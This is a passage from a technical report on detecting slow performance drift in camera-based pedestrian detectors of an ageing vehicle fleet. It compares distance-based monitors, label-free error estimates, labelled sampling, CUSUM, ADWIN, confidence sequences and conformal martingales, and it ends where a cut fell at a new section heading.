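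In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested SafeML on NuImages, which contains 93,000 annotated street images. They cut out the annotated objects, trained a neural network to sort them into 23 classes and calculated five distances between the training and test images of each class. Accuracy averaged 91% and was lowest for barriers, at 76%. Barriers also had unusually large distances, which the researchers attributed to the variety within the class. They concluded that a vehicle could use the method to detect drift early. But their training and test images came from the same collection, so nothing had drifted. The result shows that varied classes are harder to recognise, but not that the distance grows as a camera ages. The researchers also set no alarm threshold.

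In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) studied the threshold and the batch size. They trained classifiers in a driving simulator to classify a vehicle's driving style as safe, moderate or dangerous. A power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a given difference, showed that they needed at least 91 frames. They used 120, or four seconds of driving. For one classifier, misclassified data lay about 4.5 times as far from the training data as correctly classified data.

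The alarm test was lenient. It compared batches in which all 120 frames were wrong with batches in which 96 were right (80% accuracy), whereas an alarm for the example fleet has to detect a fall from 98% to 96%. The distance for misclassified data also grew with the number of samples, so a threshold chosen for one batch size may not suit another. On real photographs of traffic signs, the distances completely separated right answers from wrong ones, but most of the wrong answers involved a class of sign left out of the training data. Errors on hazy pictures of familiar signs are probably much harder to detect.

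*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a risk model for a simulated convoy of vehicles that reads speed-limit signs. For each of the three colour channels, the monitor calculates the Wasserstein distance between an image and the training data. It then draws random samples from the training data and finds the share that lie at least as far away. If this share, the p-value, is 0.01 or less in any channel, the monitor marks the sign reading as unreliable and the vehicle falls back on a simpler mode. With three channels, chance alone could flag up to 3% of healthy images, which is nearly one every second at 30 frames per second. Repeated tests therefore need their own safeguards, which the next section covers.

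*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026), a more recent comparison, also used a large shift. It tested Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Wasserstein and other detectors on aerial photographs, in windows of 16 to 64 images. Larger windows generally helped, but how much depended on the method, the neural network and the dataset. In the case it describes most fully, the network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on the new images, about seven times the loss that the fleet's safety case allows. None of these tests followed a sensor as it aged.

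### Estimating errors from the model's own confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, which can be used to estimate the error rate without labels. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Kivimäki and colleagues proved that a calibrated model's average confidence is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

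Confidence-based performance estimation extends this to the miss rate by averaging the confidence of positive and negative answers separately. Suppose a detector examines 11,000 image regions. It reports a person in 1,000 of them, with an average confidence of 98%, and nobody in the other 10,000, with an average confidence of 99.8%. The expected number of people correctly detected is 980 and the expected number missed is 20, so the estimated miss rate is 20/(980 + 20), or 2%.

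Now suppose that haze lowers the true accuracy of the "nobody" answers to 99.6%, but their confidence stays at 99.8%. The detector misses 40 of 1,020 people (3.9%), but the estimated miss rate is still 2%. Overconfidence of only 0.2 percentage points has hidden a rise in the miss rate that uses up almost the whole margin between release and the drift limit.

Average thresholded confidence, introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), depends less on the exact confidence values. Engineers use labelled data from before release to set a threshold t so that the share of scores below t equals the known error rate. In the field, the share of scores below t is the estimated error rate. If t is 0.6, and 2% of scores fell below it at release but 3% do in year five, the estimate rises from 2% to 3%. This works only if the threshold still separates right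 from wrong answers in the same proportions.

Ageing can break both methods, because a model is calibrated only for a particular dataset. As a lens hazes over, the outline of a distant person fades into the background, and the network may report an empty scene with full confidence. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that label-free estimates commonly assume no concept shift, and the sagging mount breaks this assumption. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) warns that confidence-based estimation may then understate the change in performance. The manufacturer can recalibrate the scores whenever new labels arrive, but between those dates it can only assume that they remain calibrated, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) acknowledges.

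Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues trained classifiers on three collections of chest X-rays and estimated their performance without labels in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (2025). Estimated accuracy was off by about 0.7 percentage points on new images from the same collection and by about 5 points on images from the others. Confidence-based estimation did considerably worse for recall, the share of true cases found. When the researchers varied the share of patients with the disease, every method performed poorly.

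Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrated each class separately, because a single correction for all classes tends to leave a model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Across three classification tasks with 197 kinds of shift, this reduced the average error in estimated recall from 20.4 to 15.0 percentage points, which is still several times the fleet's entire drift limit.

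The results of Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, are the most relevant to sensing, since they come from a real radar that watched ships and buoys for three days as the sea state changed. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70. They averaged the estimation errors so that severe failures counted as much as mild ones:

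| Method | Average error of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27 points |
| Zang and colleagues' basic method | 3.8 points |
| The same with a learned threshold | 2.2 points |

The two older methods understated the error rate most when the detector was at its worst. The new methods compare the detector's outputs with the class proportions in its training data. If 10% of inputs should contain a target and the detector reports one in only 6%, at least 4% of its answers must be wrong. This comparison depends on the proportions staying the same, but on a building site the number of people changes with the weather and the stage of the work. Even an average estimation error of 2.2 points would exceed the 2-point gap between 2% and the fleet's limit of 4%.

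Confidence is more useful than an image's distance from the training data for choosing which images a human should check. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), the wrong answer had lower confidence in about 92% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Distance ranked 82% of such pairs correctly, and adding it to the confidence scores made the ranking worse. The test used standard images without drift and a single training run, so confidence might not remain the better measure with a worn lens.

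A pedestrian detector usually draws boxes around the people it finds, so a person without a box has no score to average. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead make altered copies of each image and measure how well the boxes from the different copies overlap. On two public datasets, their score had over 90% congruence with measures that require labels. But if the detector misses a person in every copy, there are still no boxes to compare for that person.

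### Hindsight labels and second sensors

Borth and colleagues describe a way for a vehicle to generate some of its own labels. When the camera detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, that person was almost certainly also there a moment earlier, at 20 metres. The vehicle keeps a short record of its detections and its own movement, and works out in what share of frames it detected the person at each distance. If it should have detected the person reliably at 20 metres but didn't, and neither rain nor fog explains the failure, something is wrong with the camera or the model. The method needs no human labelling and gives a result within seconds.

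The vehicle also has to check that the person was visible at 20 metres, because someone who steps out from behind a truck at 12 metres was hidden until then. So far the idea has been tested in simulated scenes, where Borth and colleagues measured how often different detectors found pedestrians at about 20 metres.

Hindsight labels leave out people the detector never finds. Suppose that a detection at 10 metres is late but still in time, and that out of 1,000 encounters a detector finds 930 people at 20 metres, 50 only at 10 metres and 20 not at all. Hindsight labels cover only the 980 people found, of whom 5.1% were found late. If wear turns another 20 prompt detections into complete misses, the miss rate doubles from 2% to 4%, but the late share rises only to 5.2%. Hindsight labels can therefore warn that detections are getting later, but a safety case cannot use them to measure misses.

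As a partial remedy, Borth and colleagues propose counting the pedestrians a vehicle detects. If it detects four on a stretch of road that normally has eight to ten, chance or parked cars may explain the difference, but such effects average out over many trips. In the example fleet, however, an increase in the miss rate from 2% to 4% lowers the count by only 2%. The number of people on building sites surely varies by more than that from one quarter to the next.

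A second sensor can detect some of the people the camera missed. Suppose the camera misses 20 people in 1,000 encounters and a radar misses 100. If the misses are independent, the radar detects 18 of the camera's 20, and the camera's miss rate among the 900 people the radar detects is the correct 2%. If dust or distance affects both sensors, the radar might detect only 10 of those 20, which gives an estimate of 1.1%. Zang and colleagues raise the same problem for pairs of similar detectors trained on the same data. When both make the same mistake, they do not disagree, so the estimate is too low. A sensor that works on a different physical principle should share fewer mistakes with a camera than a second camera would.

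### Drawing the labelled sample

A labelled sample is the only signal in the table that measures the miss rate directly, and its precision follows from a simple formula. For a miss rate p and n independent encounters, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 2,000, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000) = 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points. If the true rate in a quarter is 2%, the measured rate will usually fall between about 1.4% and 2.6%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

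How vehicles select recordings matters even more. If a vehicle uploads a clip only when its detector finds a person, the sample contains no complete misses, however many clips there are. Selection therefore has to be independent of the detector. For example, a timer could save twelve minutes of video from each vehicle every quarter, at random moments. Across 10,000 vehicles, that is 2,000 hours of video, enough for about 2,000 encounters. To avoid having reviewers watch all of it, the manufacturer can use a larger, slower model to pick out possible people. Reviewers then need to check a random sample of the video that model discarded, because otherwise the count omits the people it missed.

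A simple random sample contains few encounters from the oldest vehicles in the worst conditions, where the safety case is weakest. *Model-based metrics* (2021) notes that ordinary sample estimates are unbiased but become noisy for small groups. Suppose that 5% of encounters involve old vehicles in winter darkness, with a miss rate of 6%, and that the rate elsewhere is 1.8%. The manufacturer can leave the sample to chance or deliberately take more from the difficult group:

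| | Simple random sample | Extra labels for the difficult group |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the difficult group | about 100 | 600 |
| Labels from all others | about 1,900 | 1,400 |
| Standard error, difficult group | 2.4 points | 1.0 point |
| Standard error, whole fleet | 0.31 points | 0.34 points |

A sample of 100 labels is too small to distinguish 6% from the limit of 4%. With 600, the difference is about two standard errors, and the fleet-wide figure is only slightly less precise. To calculate that figure, the manufacturer must weight each group by its true share: 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1.8% = 2.0%. Pooling the 2,000 labels without weights would give 3.1%. Sensible ways to group such a sample include camera age, dustiness of the site, season and light, all of which the manufacturer can know before anyone looks at an image.

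The labels should also come from many vehicles. Encounters recorded by one vehicle share a lens and a site, so they carry less information than the same number from different vehicles. If each vehicle contributes m encounters, and those encounters have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 encounters from each of 20 vehicles and a correlation of just 0.02, the factor is about 3, and the standard error rises from 0.31 to 0.54 percentage points.

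Human labels also miss some encounters. If haze on the lens completely hides a distant worker, the person labeling the image cannot see the worker either, so the encounter is not counted. The manufacturer should therefore have an independent record at some sites, for example from a clean camera mounted next to the old one.

### What bandwidth and privacy rule out

At an assumed 5 megabits a second, an hour of compressed video takes up 2.25 gigabytes, and the fleet would produce about 11 petabytes a year, which is not realistic to upload. The randomly timed clips come to 450 megabytes per vehicle per quarter, which a vehicle could send over a depot's wireless network. Colour histograms need only about 3 kilobytes an hour. Heavy compression is a poor way to save space because it removes fine detail and noise, and so hides the changes that an ageing lens or sensor causes.

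The clips also show people at work, and footage of a recognisable person is personal data under European data protection law. This makes it hard to justify recording continuously or keeping raw video for fifteen years in case someone needs it. Vehicles can calculate input statistics and hindsight labels on board and send only numbers. For human labelling, the manufacturer can blur faces before upload, since the labeller only has to see that a person is there. It should measure sharpness before blurring. The manufacturer can make the frozen reference from recordings of staff who have agreed to long-term storage.

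Refusals can bias the sample as well. If dusty quarries refuse filming more often than clean building sites, the measured miss rate will be too low. The manufacturer can give extra weight to the dusty sites that remain, but if every quarry refuses, the manufacturer has no labelled evidence for quarries.

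## Detecting a slow trend with a controlled false alarm rate

Each quarter, the labelled sample gives the manufacturer of the example fleet a new estimate of the miss rate, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. The manufacturer needs a rule that raises an alarm in response to wear well before the miss rate reaches 4%. False alarms must be rare, because each one can start an investigation of 10,000 vehicles in which nothing has changed. The calculations below assume that the data are already seasonally adjusted.

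### Why the baseline must not move

Many monitors compare the latest data with the data immediately before it. In the example fleet, the difference between two quarterly measurements has a standard error of 0.31 × √2 = 0.44 points, about seven times the increase that one quarter of wear causes. Later comparisons are no more sensitive, because each one also covers only one quarter of wear. The miss rate could therefore climb from 2% to 5.75% over fifteen years without any single comparison giving good evidence of a change.

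Comparing whole years helps, and comparing each year with the first helps much more:

| Comparison | Added wear (points) | Standard error of the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter with the previous quarter | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.1 |
| Second year with the first | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| Third year with the first | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| Fourth year with the first | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Sixth year with the first | 1.25 | 0.26 | 4.8 |

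Chance alone produces a ratio of 3 or more about once in 700 comparisons, so by the end of the fourth year the wear is hard to dismiss. The manufacturer compares each year with the first, which stays fixed as the reference. If it instead compared each year with the one before, the ratio would stay near 1 for the life of the fleet.

Every later comparison uses the reference, so extra labels are worth more in the first year than in any other. With 32,000 first-year labels instead of 8,000, the ratio for the fourth year rises from 3.0 to 3.7. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) points out that machine-learning teams usually have a large set of data from before any change, which was not available in classical change detection. The manufacturer should also keep the first-year recordings and have its current reviewers relabel some of them from time to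 time. Otherwise, stricter labelling could be mistaken for lens wear.

### CUSUM

A yearly comparison ignores the order of the quarters within each year. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, uses every reading as it arrives. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write it as

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

where e_t is the new reading, ν its normal value and k a small allowance called the slack. The alarm sounds when g_t exceeds a threshold h. In a normal quarter, the slack pulls the sum back towards zero. Once the readings exceed the normal value by more than k on average, the sum climbs, and many small excesses together can trigger an alarm that none of them would trigger alone.

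For the example fleet, e_t is the measured miss rate and ν is 2%. The excess over ν, the sum, k and h are all in standard errors of 0.31 percentage points. Wear adds 0.2 a quarter, so the expected excess is 0.1 in the first quarter, 0.3 in the second, 0.5 in the third and so on. With k = 0.5 and ignoring chance, the sum starts to rise in the fourth quarter and goes 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2.0, 3.0, 4.2. With h = 4, the alarm sounds at the end of the ninth quarter, when the true miss rate is 2.56%. Chance typically moves that date by about two quarters either way.

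For a sudden jump, the usual choice of k is half the jump. A ramp has no single size, so engineers have to choose a shift that it reaches early enough and set k to half of that. Here the shift from wear reaches one standard error after fifteen months, which suggests k = 0.5. The exact value matters little, since with k = 0.25 or k = 1, and h adjusted to give the same false alarm rate, the alarm comes in the tenth quarter.

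The threshold h matters more. A standard approximation for the average number of readings before a false alarm is

ARL ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), with b = h + 1.17

where ARL stands for average run length. With k = 0.5, it gives:

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of one in 15 years | Alarm for real wear after | True miss rate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 17 years | 58% | 2 years | 2.50% |
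| 4 | 85 years | 16% | 2.25 years | 2.56% |
| 6 | 650 years | 2% | 2.75 years | 2.69% |

Raising the threshold from the lowest value to the highest delays detection by nine months and removes nearly all the false alarms. This is worthwhile for slow wear, because the miss rate rises by less than 0.2 points over that time.

The approximation assumes that the manufacturer knows the normal value exactly. If the true rate at release was 2.1% rather than 2.0%, the sum gains about 0.3 every quarter even without drift, and with h = 4 the average time to a false alarm drops from 85 years to 14. False alarms also become more frequent when labels come in clusters from a few vehicles, unless the manufacturer uses the larger standard error that such clusters produce.

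The safety case already expects wear of 0.25 points a year, so an alarm in the third year would only confirm the forecast. Setting ν to the forecast, 2 + 0.25·t, is more useful because an alarm then means the fleet is ageing faster than planned. This baseline rises, but the manufacturer fixed it at release, so later data cannot change it. If wear is twice as fast as forecast, the excess grows by 0.25 points a year and the table still roughly applies. With h = 4, the alarm then comes when the miss rate is about 3.1%, less than a year before the first winter above 4%.

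### Moving averages and ADWIN

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, blends each new reading x_t into the old average:

z_t = λ·x_t + (1 − λ)·z_{t−1}

With λ = 0.2, the latest quarter has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and a quarter three years old 1.4%. Whether this declining weight on older data is harmful depends on how engineers use the average.

The average works well as an estimate of the present miss rate, to be compared with a fixed 2%. Its standard error is 0.31 × √(λ/(2 − λ)) = 0.10 points, and an alarm set three standard errors above 2%, at 2.31%, is triggered in the ninth quarter, as with the CUSUM. The same average fails as a baseline for judging new readings, because it follows the wear upwards. However long the wear continues, the gap between a new reading and the average settles at 0.0625/λ = 0.31 points, about one standard error of a single reading.

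ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses for itself how much of the past to keep. As Moura, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift*, the method keeps a window of recent data, splits it into an older and a newer part, and discards old data if the two parts differ significantly. In the version that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, parts with n₀ and n₁ readings differ significantly if their means are further apart than

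√((2/m)·σ²·ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m))·ln(2/δ′)

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, σ² is the variance within the window, and δ′ is the permitted error rate δ divided by the logarithm of the window's length.

Suppose the example fleet applies ADWIN to individual encounters with δ = 5%. After four years, the two halves of the window differ by 0.50 percentage points and the threshold is 0.66. After five years, the difference is 0.63 and the threshold is 0.60, so the first alarm comes just before the end of the fifth year, at a miss rate of about 3.2%. ADWIN then drops its oldest data until no split shows a significant difference. After that, it keeps roughly the last five years of data, raises further alarms as the wear continues, and has no record of the fleet when it was new. When the true miss rate reaches 4%, the average over the window is about 3.4%.

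Forgetting old data helps when old conditions no longer matter. Moura and colleagues used ADWIN to trigger retraining in a model that detects memory leaks on a database server. A model trained only at low load dropped from an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of almost 1 to 0.77 at medium load. The version with ADWIN stayed above 0.93 in every test. But a safety case depends on how far conditions have moved since installation, which didn't matter for this server, whose load changed within hours.

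### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose the manufacturer skips the CUSUM and tests every quarter whether the miss rate is above 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over 60 quarters, a fleet that never changes would produce three false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) demonstrated the same effect. They drew up to 1,000 random values with a known mean and calculated a standard lower bound on that mean, which should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they checked it repeatedly as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

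The obvious remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. For 60 tests, each would get 0.05/60, which raises the threshold from 1.6 standard errors to 3.1. This is safe but stricter than necessary if the tests share most of their data, because their errors then tend to coincide. Cobb and Van Looveren discuss detectors that compare a sliding window with reference data, where consecutive tests have all but one observation in common. In their experiments, detectors with a conventional threshold had false alarm rates orders of magnitude below the nominal limit. Such a detector loses much of its power to detect real changes, and the team using it doesn't know how much.

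A confidence sequence avoids both problems. An ordinary confidence bound holds with probability 1 − δ at one time chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds L_1, L_2, … that all hold together with that probability:

P(L_t ≤ R for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

where R is the true error rate. Engineers can look as often as they like and stop whenever they like. In the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, an alarm sounds when L_t exceeds an upper bound on the error rate at release plus a chosen tolerance, or simply a fixed limit. The labels may arrive late or in batches.

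One way to construct such bounds is to bet. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, start with a wealth of 1 and bet that the error rate is above a level ε:

M_t = ∏ (1 + λ_i·(z_i − ε))

Here z_i is 1 for a miss and 0 for a person found, and λ_i is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. With ε = 4% and λ = 0.25, each person found multiplies the wealth by 0.99, and each miss multiplies it by 1.24. If the true rate is exactly 4%, the expected factor is 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 1.24 = 1, so the game is fair. At any lower rate, the wealth shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth in such a game has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ, so for δ = 5% the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20. At a true rate of 5%, this takes about 2,500 encounters, a little over one quarter's worth of labels. The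 confidence sequence consists of the values of ε for which the wealth has not yet reached 20.

### Averages since release

When the error rate changes over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, which is the average of the error rates at all times so far. Their betting bound no longer applies, because it requires every observation to have the same mean. They instead use the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which allows the mean to vary. In a simulation where the frequency of one class rose from 25% to 85% in steps, this bound consistently detected the harmful increase.

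For the example fleet, the average miss rate since release is

(1/t) · ∫₀ᵗ (2 + 0.25·s) ds = 2 + 0.125·t

The average miss rate since release rises at half the speed of the actual miss rate. When the actual rate passes 4% in year eight, the average is only 3%. The average reaches 4% after sixteen years, one year after the last vehicle retires, and its lower bound would take longer. The method's guarantee is sound, but it applies to this average, which the safety case does not limit.

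Lowering the alarm level to 3% would correct this if the wear were linear. If the wear grows with the square of time, the average excess is a third of the current excess, so the average is only 2.67% when the actual rate reaches 4%. A more robust solution, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe, is to start a new test every quarter and raise an alarm when any test does. A test that starts in year seven doesn't include the good results from year one in its average. However, this method gives a weaker guarantee. With δ = 1% for each test, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 quarters, or 25 years, but a false alarm is certain over a long enough period.

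Timans and colleagues instead test whether the current rate has ever exceeded ε. Old results also affect this test, because a bettor who bets through the good years loses money. With λ = 0.25 and a true miss rate of 2.5%, the wealth shrinks by a factor of about 7,000 in a single quarter, and later bets have to win that back. Their estimate of the worst-case delay therefore grows with the length of the safe period. To limit the loss, they bet nothing while the estimated error rate is below ε. But if that estimate were an average since release, betting would not begin until year sixteen. They can also restrict the calculation to a sliding window of recent observations, which speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely.

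One test of the method used real wear, the gradual decay of a compressor in a ship's gas turbine. A model trained on the healthy state then ran on about 12,000 recordings. The method had the shortest delay of those with a false alarm guarantee. A plain running average raised false alarms, especially with short windows. However, the model received the correct answer after every prediction, while the example fleet has labels for only a few encounters.

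With so few labels, even ideal bets are slow to detect a gradual rise in the miss rate. The logarithm of the wealth grows by roughly (p − ε)²/(2ε(1 − ε)) per encounter, where p is the true rate, so it grows very slowly just after p passes ε. If the manufacturer sets ε to 3%, which the fleet reaches after four years, the alarm comes about 2.2 years later, in the winter when the miss rate first exceeds 4%. With ε at 2.5%, the alarm comes in year four, at a rate of 3%. The manufacturer should therefore choose ε by working backwards from the date it needs the warning.

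### Replacing the labels with an error estimator

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues adapted the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas for products that receive no labels in use (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, 2024). They train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the main model's error from the input. These predictions are often poor, so the method uses only how they rank the inputs.

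Before release, the team uses labelled data to choose two thresholds, one that defines a large true error and one on the estimated error. Inputs above the second threshold get a flag. A search over many pairs of thresholds finds the pair that flags as many large errors as possible, while at most 20% of the flags are wrong. In the field, the system counts flags and calculates

L = share flagged − share wrongly flagged at release − w_t − w_n

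where w_t and w_n allow for chance in the field data and the release data. An alarm sounds when L exceeds an upper bound on the share of correctly flagged errors at release, plus a tolerance.

The method was tested on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. Even so, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The original method, applied directly to the estimated errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same method would have raised an alarm with the true errors, so each method had a slightly different target.

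Natural changes were harder to detect. Models trained on 2014 income data from one US state were tested on other states and on years up to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts with 1.9% false alarms, while the direct approach detected only 1% of the shifts. In another comparison, Detectron, which trains a new model to disagree with the old one, detected 98% of shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. With the same data, the method of Amoukou and colleagues detected 74%, with 4% false alarms.

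The false alarm guarantee assumes that wrong flags do not become more common after release. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held about half the time. When it failed, the increase was often below 0.01, or one percentage point. That is small in their experiments, but a one-point increase would be half of the example fleet's margin between 2% and 4%. A hazy lens could plausibly cause such an increase by making easy images look difficult. It could also hide a distant person from both the detector and the error estimator, so that the miss is not flagged. The method also tests an average since release, so it responds to a slow trend as late as the labelled version does. It is therefore better suited to deciding where to collect labels than to supporting a claim about the miss rate.

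### Conformal martingales

Another group of methods uses betting to test whether new data still resemble old data. The system scores each new example by how badly the model's prediction fits, then calculates p, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. To bet that fits are getting worse, the system multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p after each example, a factor of 1.4 for p = 0.1 and 0.6 for p = 0.9. This wealth is called a conformal test martingale, and Ville's inequality again limits the false alarms.

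The standard form of this method is poor at detecting ageing. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran it 50 times on each of several simulated drifts, and it detected only the sharp ones consistently. A slow harmful drift and a slow harmless one produced similar curves. When the data were bad from the start, the wealth did not grow, because there were no better data to compare them with. The wealth can also shrink after a while, as the changed data join the old scores and become normal, which is the moving baseline problem again.

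*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) develops a weighted version that tolerates mild changes in the inputs. A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, detects when they start to shift. The system then stops adding new scores to the old ones and gives more weight to old examples that resemble the current inputs. If the weighted scores still explain the model's errors, no alarm sounds. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is a concept shift, such as the sagging camera mount. If both do, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights to correct.

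On three tabular datasets with a sudden concept shift, the method needed on average 116, 190 and 173 observations to raise an alarm. The sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537, 603 and 803 at the same permitted false alarm rate. On small photographs with altered brightness, the standard martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level. The weighted martingale raised one only at the most severe level, with 30% of the images left clean.

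This tolerance is risky for the example fleet. Suppose some release images were hazy, and the detector missed more people in them. As the lenses wear, the system gives these images more weight, so its expected miss rate rises. The actual miss rate then matches the expected one, and the system raises no alarm even if the actual rate passes 4%. Prinster and colleagues also designed the method for models that output a range of answers and can widen it when conditions get worse. A pedestrian detector that reports a person or nobody has no such range. The speed advantage comes from sudden shifts, and it is doubtful that it would carry over to wear that takes years.

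The theory also requires that the next observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition, and Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample. Their experiments are unaffected, but a stream of consecutive encounters from one vehicle could well violate the condition. Drawing each label from a different vehicle, in random order, makes a violation much less likely.

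### Which detectors respond to a ramp

Few benchmarks include a gradual change with a known start. Mittag and colleagues built one in which a trained model lands a simulated spacecraft on the moon. In their gradual-drift test, the spacecraft begins to respond more strongly than it should at step 166 of 500. The fault grows over the next 200 steps and then stays constant. Eight detectors score every step without receiving labels.

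A group of neural networks that predicts the lander's next state was the best of the eight detectors at telling faulty steps from clean ones. In pairs of one faulty and one clean step, it gave the faulty step the higher score about 87% of the time. But its alarm came on average 326 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334, so in most runs it was practically useless as a warning. Its threshold was the highest score seen on clean validation data, which a slow fault rarely exceeds. A detector based on simple statistics of a moving window, such as averages and slopes, ranked 80% of pairs correctly and raised its alarm after 81 steps, the fastest of the eight.

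CUSUM ranked only 49.5% of pairs correctly over all nine types of fault, which is no better than chance, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to suit sustained changes. The signal it summed is probably the reason. The CUSUM score tended to rise towards the end of even a healthy landing, and this rise cannot be distinguished from a fault in a cumulative sum. A seasonal cycle would have the same effect on the example fleet, so the CUSUM calculation above works only because the miss rate has a stable normal value after seasonal adjustment.

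The benchmark covers one simulated craft, one trained model and 20 landings per fault, and its ramp lasts seconds, whereas a lens degrades over years. It therefore gives little reason to prefer one detector over another for a vehicle fleet. It does show that how well a detector ranks examples is a poor guide to when its alarm will sound, so a manufacturer should test the complete alarm rule, including the threshold, on a simulated ramp at the rate of drift it expects.

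### A set of tests for the example fleet

No single rule can measure total wear, notice unexpected ageing early and catch a camera that came loose this morning. Three simple tests can divide the work:

| Test | Data | Baseline | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | All labels from the past year | First year of service | Yearly |
| Trend test (CUSUM) | Quarterly miss rate | Forecast fixed at release | Quarterly |
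| Fast test for sudden faults | Reference target and input statistics from each vehicle | The vehicle's own recent weeks | Daily |

The frozen reference gives the total loss since release and its uncertainty, for example 1.25 ± 0.26 points in the sixth year. The manufacturer can compare this estimate directly with the margin in the safety case.

For the trend test, a threshold of h = 6 limits the chance of a false alarm over the fleet's life to about 2%. After four years, a straight line fitted to the same sixteen quarterly figures rises by 0.25 ± 0.08 points a year. If that trend continues, the line reaches 4% in year eight, but a slope one standard error higher or lower would move this to 6.6 or 10.6 years. This estimate is too uncertain for scheduling a replacement, but it is good enough to start preparing one.

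The fast test has to work without labels, because 2,000 labels a quarter give each vehicle only one every fifteen months. A moving baseline is the right choice for this test. Wear and seasons barely change the images within two weeks, so a moving average adjusts to them, while a cracked lens or a knocked mount stands out. With 10,000 vehicles each tested once a day, a false alarm rate of 5% would mean 500 false alarms a day, and even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean one a day. Requiring an alarm on two days in a row removes most of the alarms that occur by chance, but not those caused by mud, which can stay on a lens all week. The first response to a repeated alarm should therefore be to wipe the lens and test again.

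## Separating ageing from seasons, use and repairs

When a trend test raises an alarm, the manufacturer of the example fleet knows that the miss rate has risen, but not why. The right response depends on the cause. A scratched lens needs replacing. If the sites have changed, for example because workers now wear different protective clothing, new lenses won't help and the model may need new training data. A rise caused by winter may need no response. Borth and colleagues describe the same choice between restoring the hardware a model depends on and updating the model to fit a changed world. After a wrong diagnosis, the manufacturer could replace 10,000 cameras without lowering the miss rate.

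### How a season hides wear

In the example fleet, the miss rate is 2.56% in the first midwinter and 2.44% in the fourth summer, after three and a half more years of wear. With a standard error of 0.31 points, the two rates are indistinguishable. A manufacturer that measured only on those two dates would conclude that its cameras do not age, because the miss rate falls by a full percentage point from winter peak to summer low, as much as wear adds in four years.

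It is just as easy to overestimate wear. The rate rises from 1.69% in the first summer to 2.81% the following winter. Extrapolating from those two readings gives an increase of 2.25 points a year, nine times the true effect of wear.

*How Does Wind Project Performance Change with Age in the United States?* (Hamilton, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) fitted the monthly output of individual wind plants with a straight line in age, plus a sine and a cosine with a one-year period. With these seasonal terms, the average plant lost an estimated 0.10 percentage points of capacity factor (output as a share of the maximum) each year. Without them, the estimate was 0.04 points and not clearly different from zero. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

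### Comparisons that cancel the season

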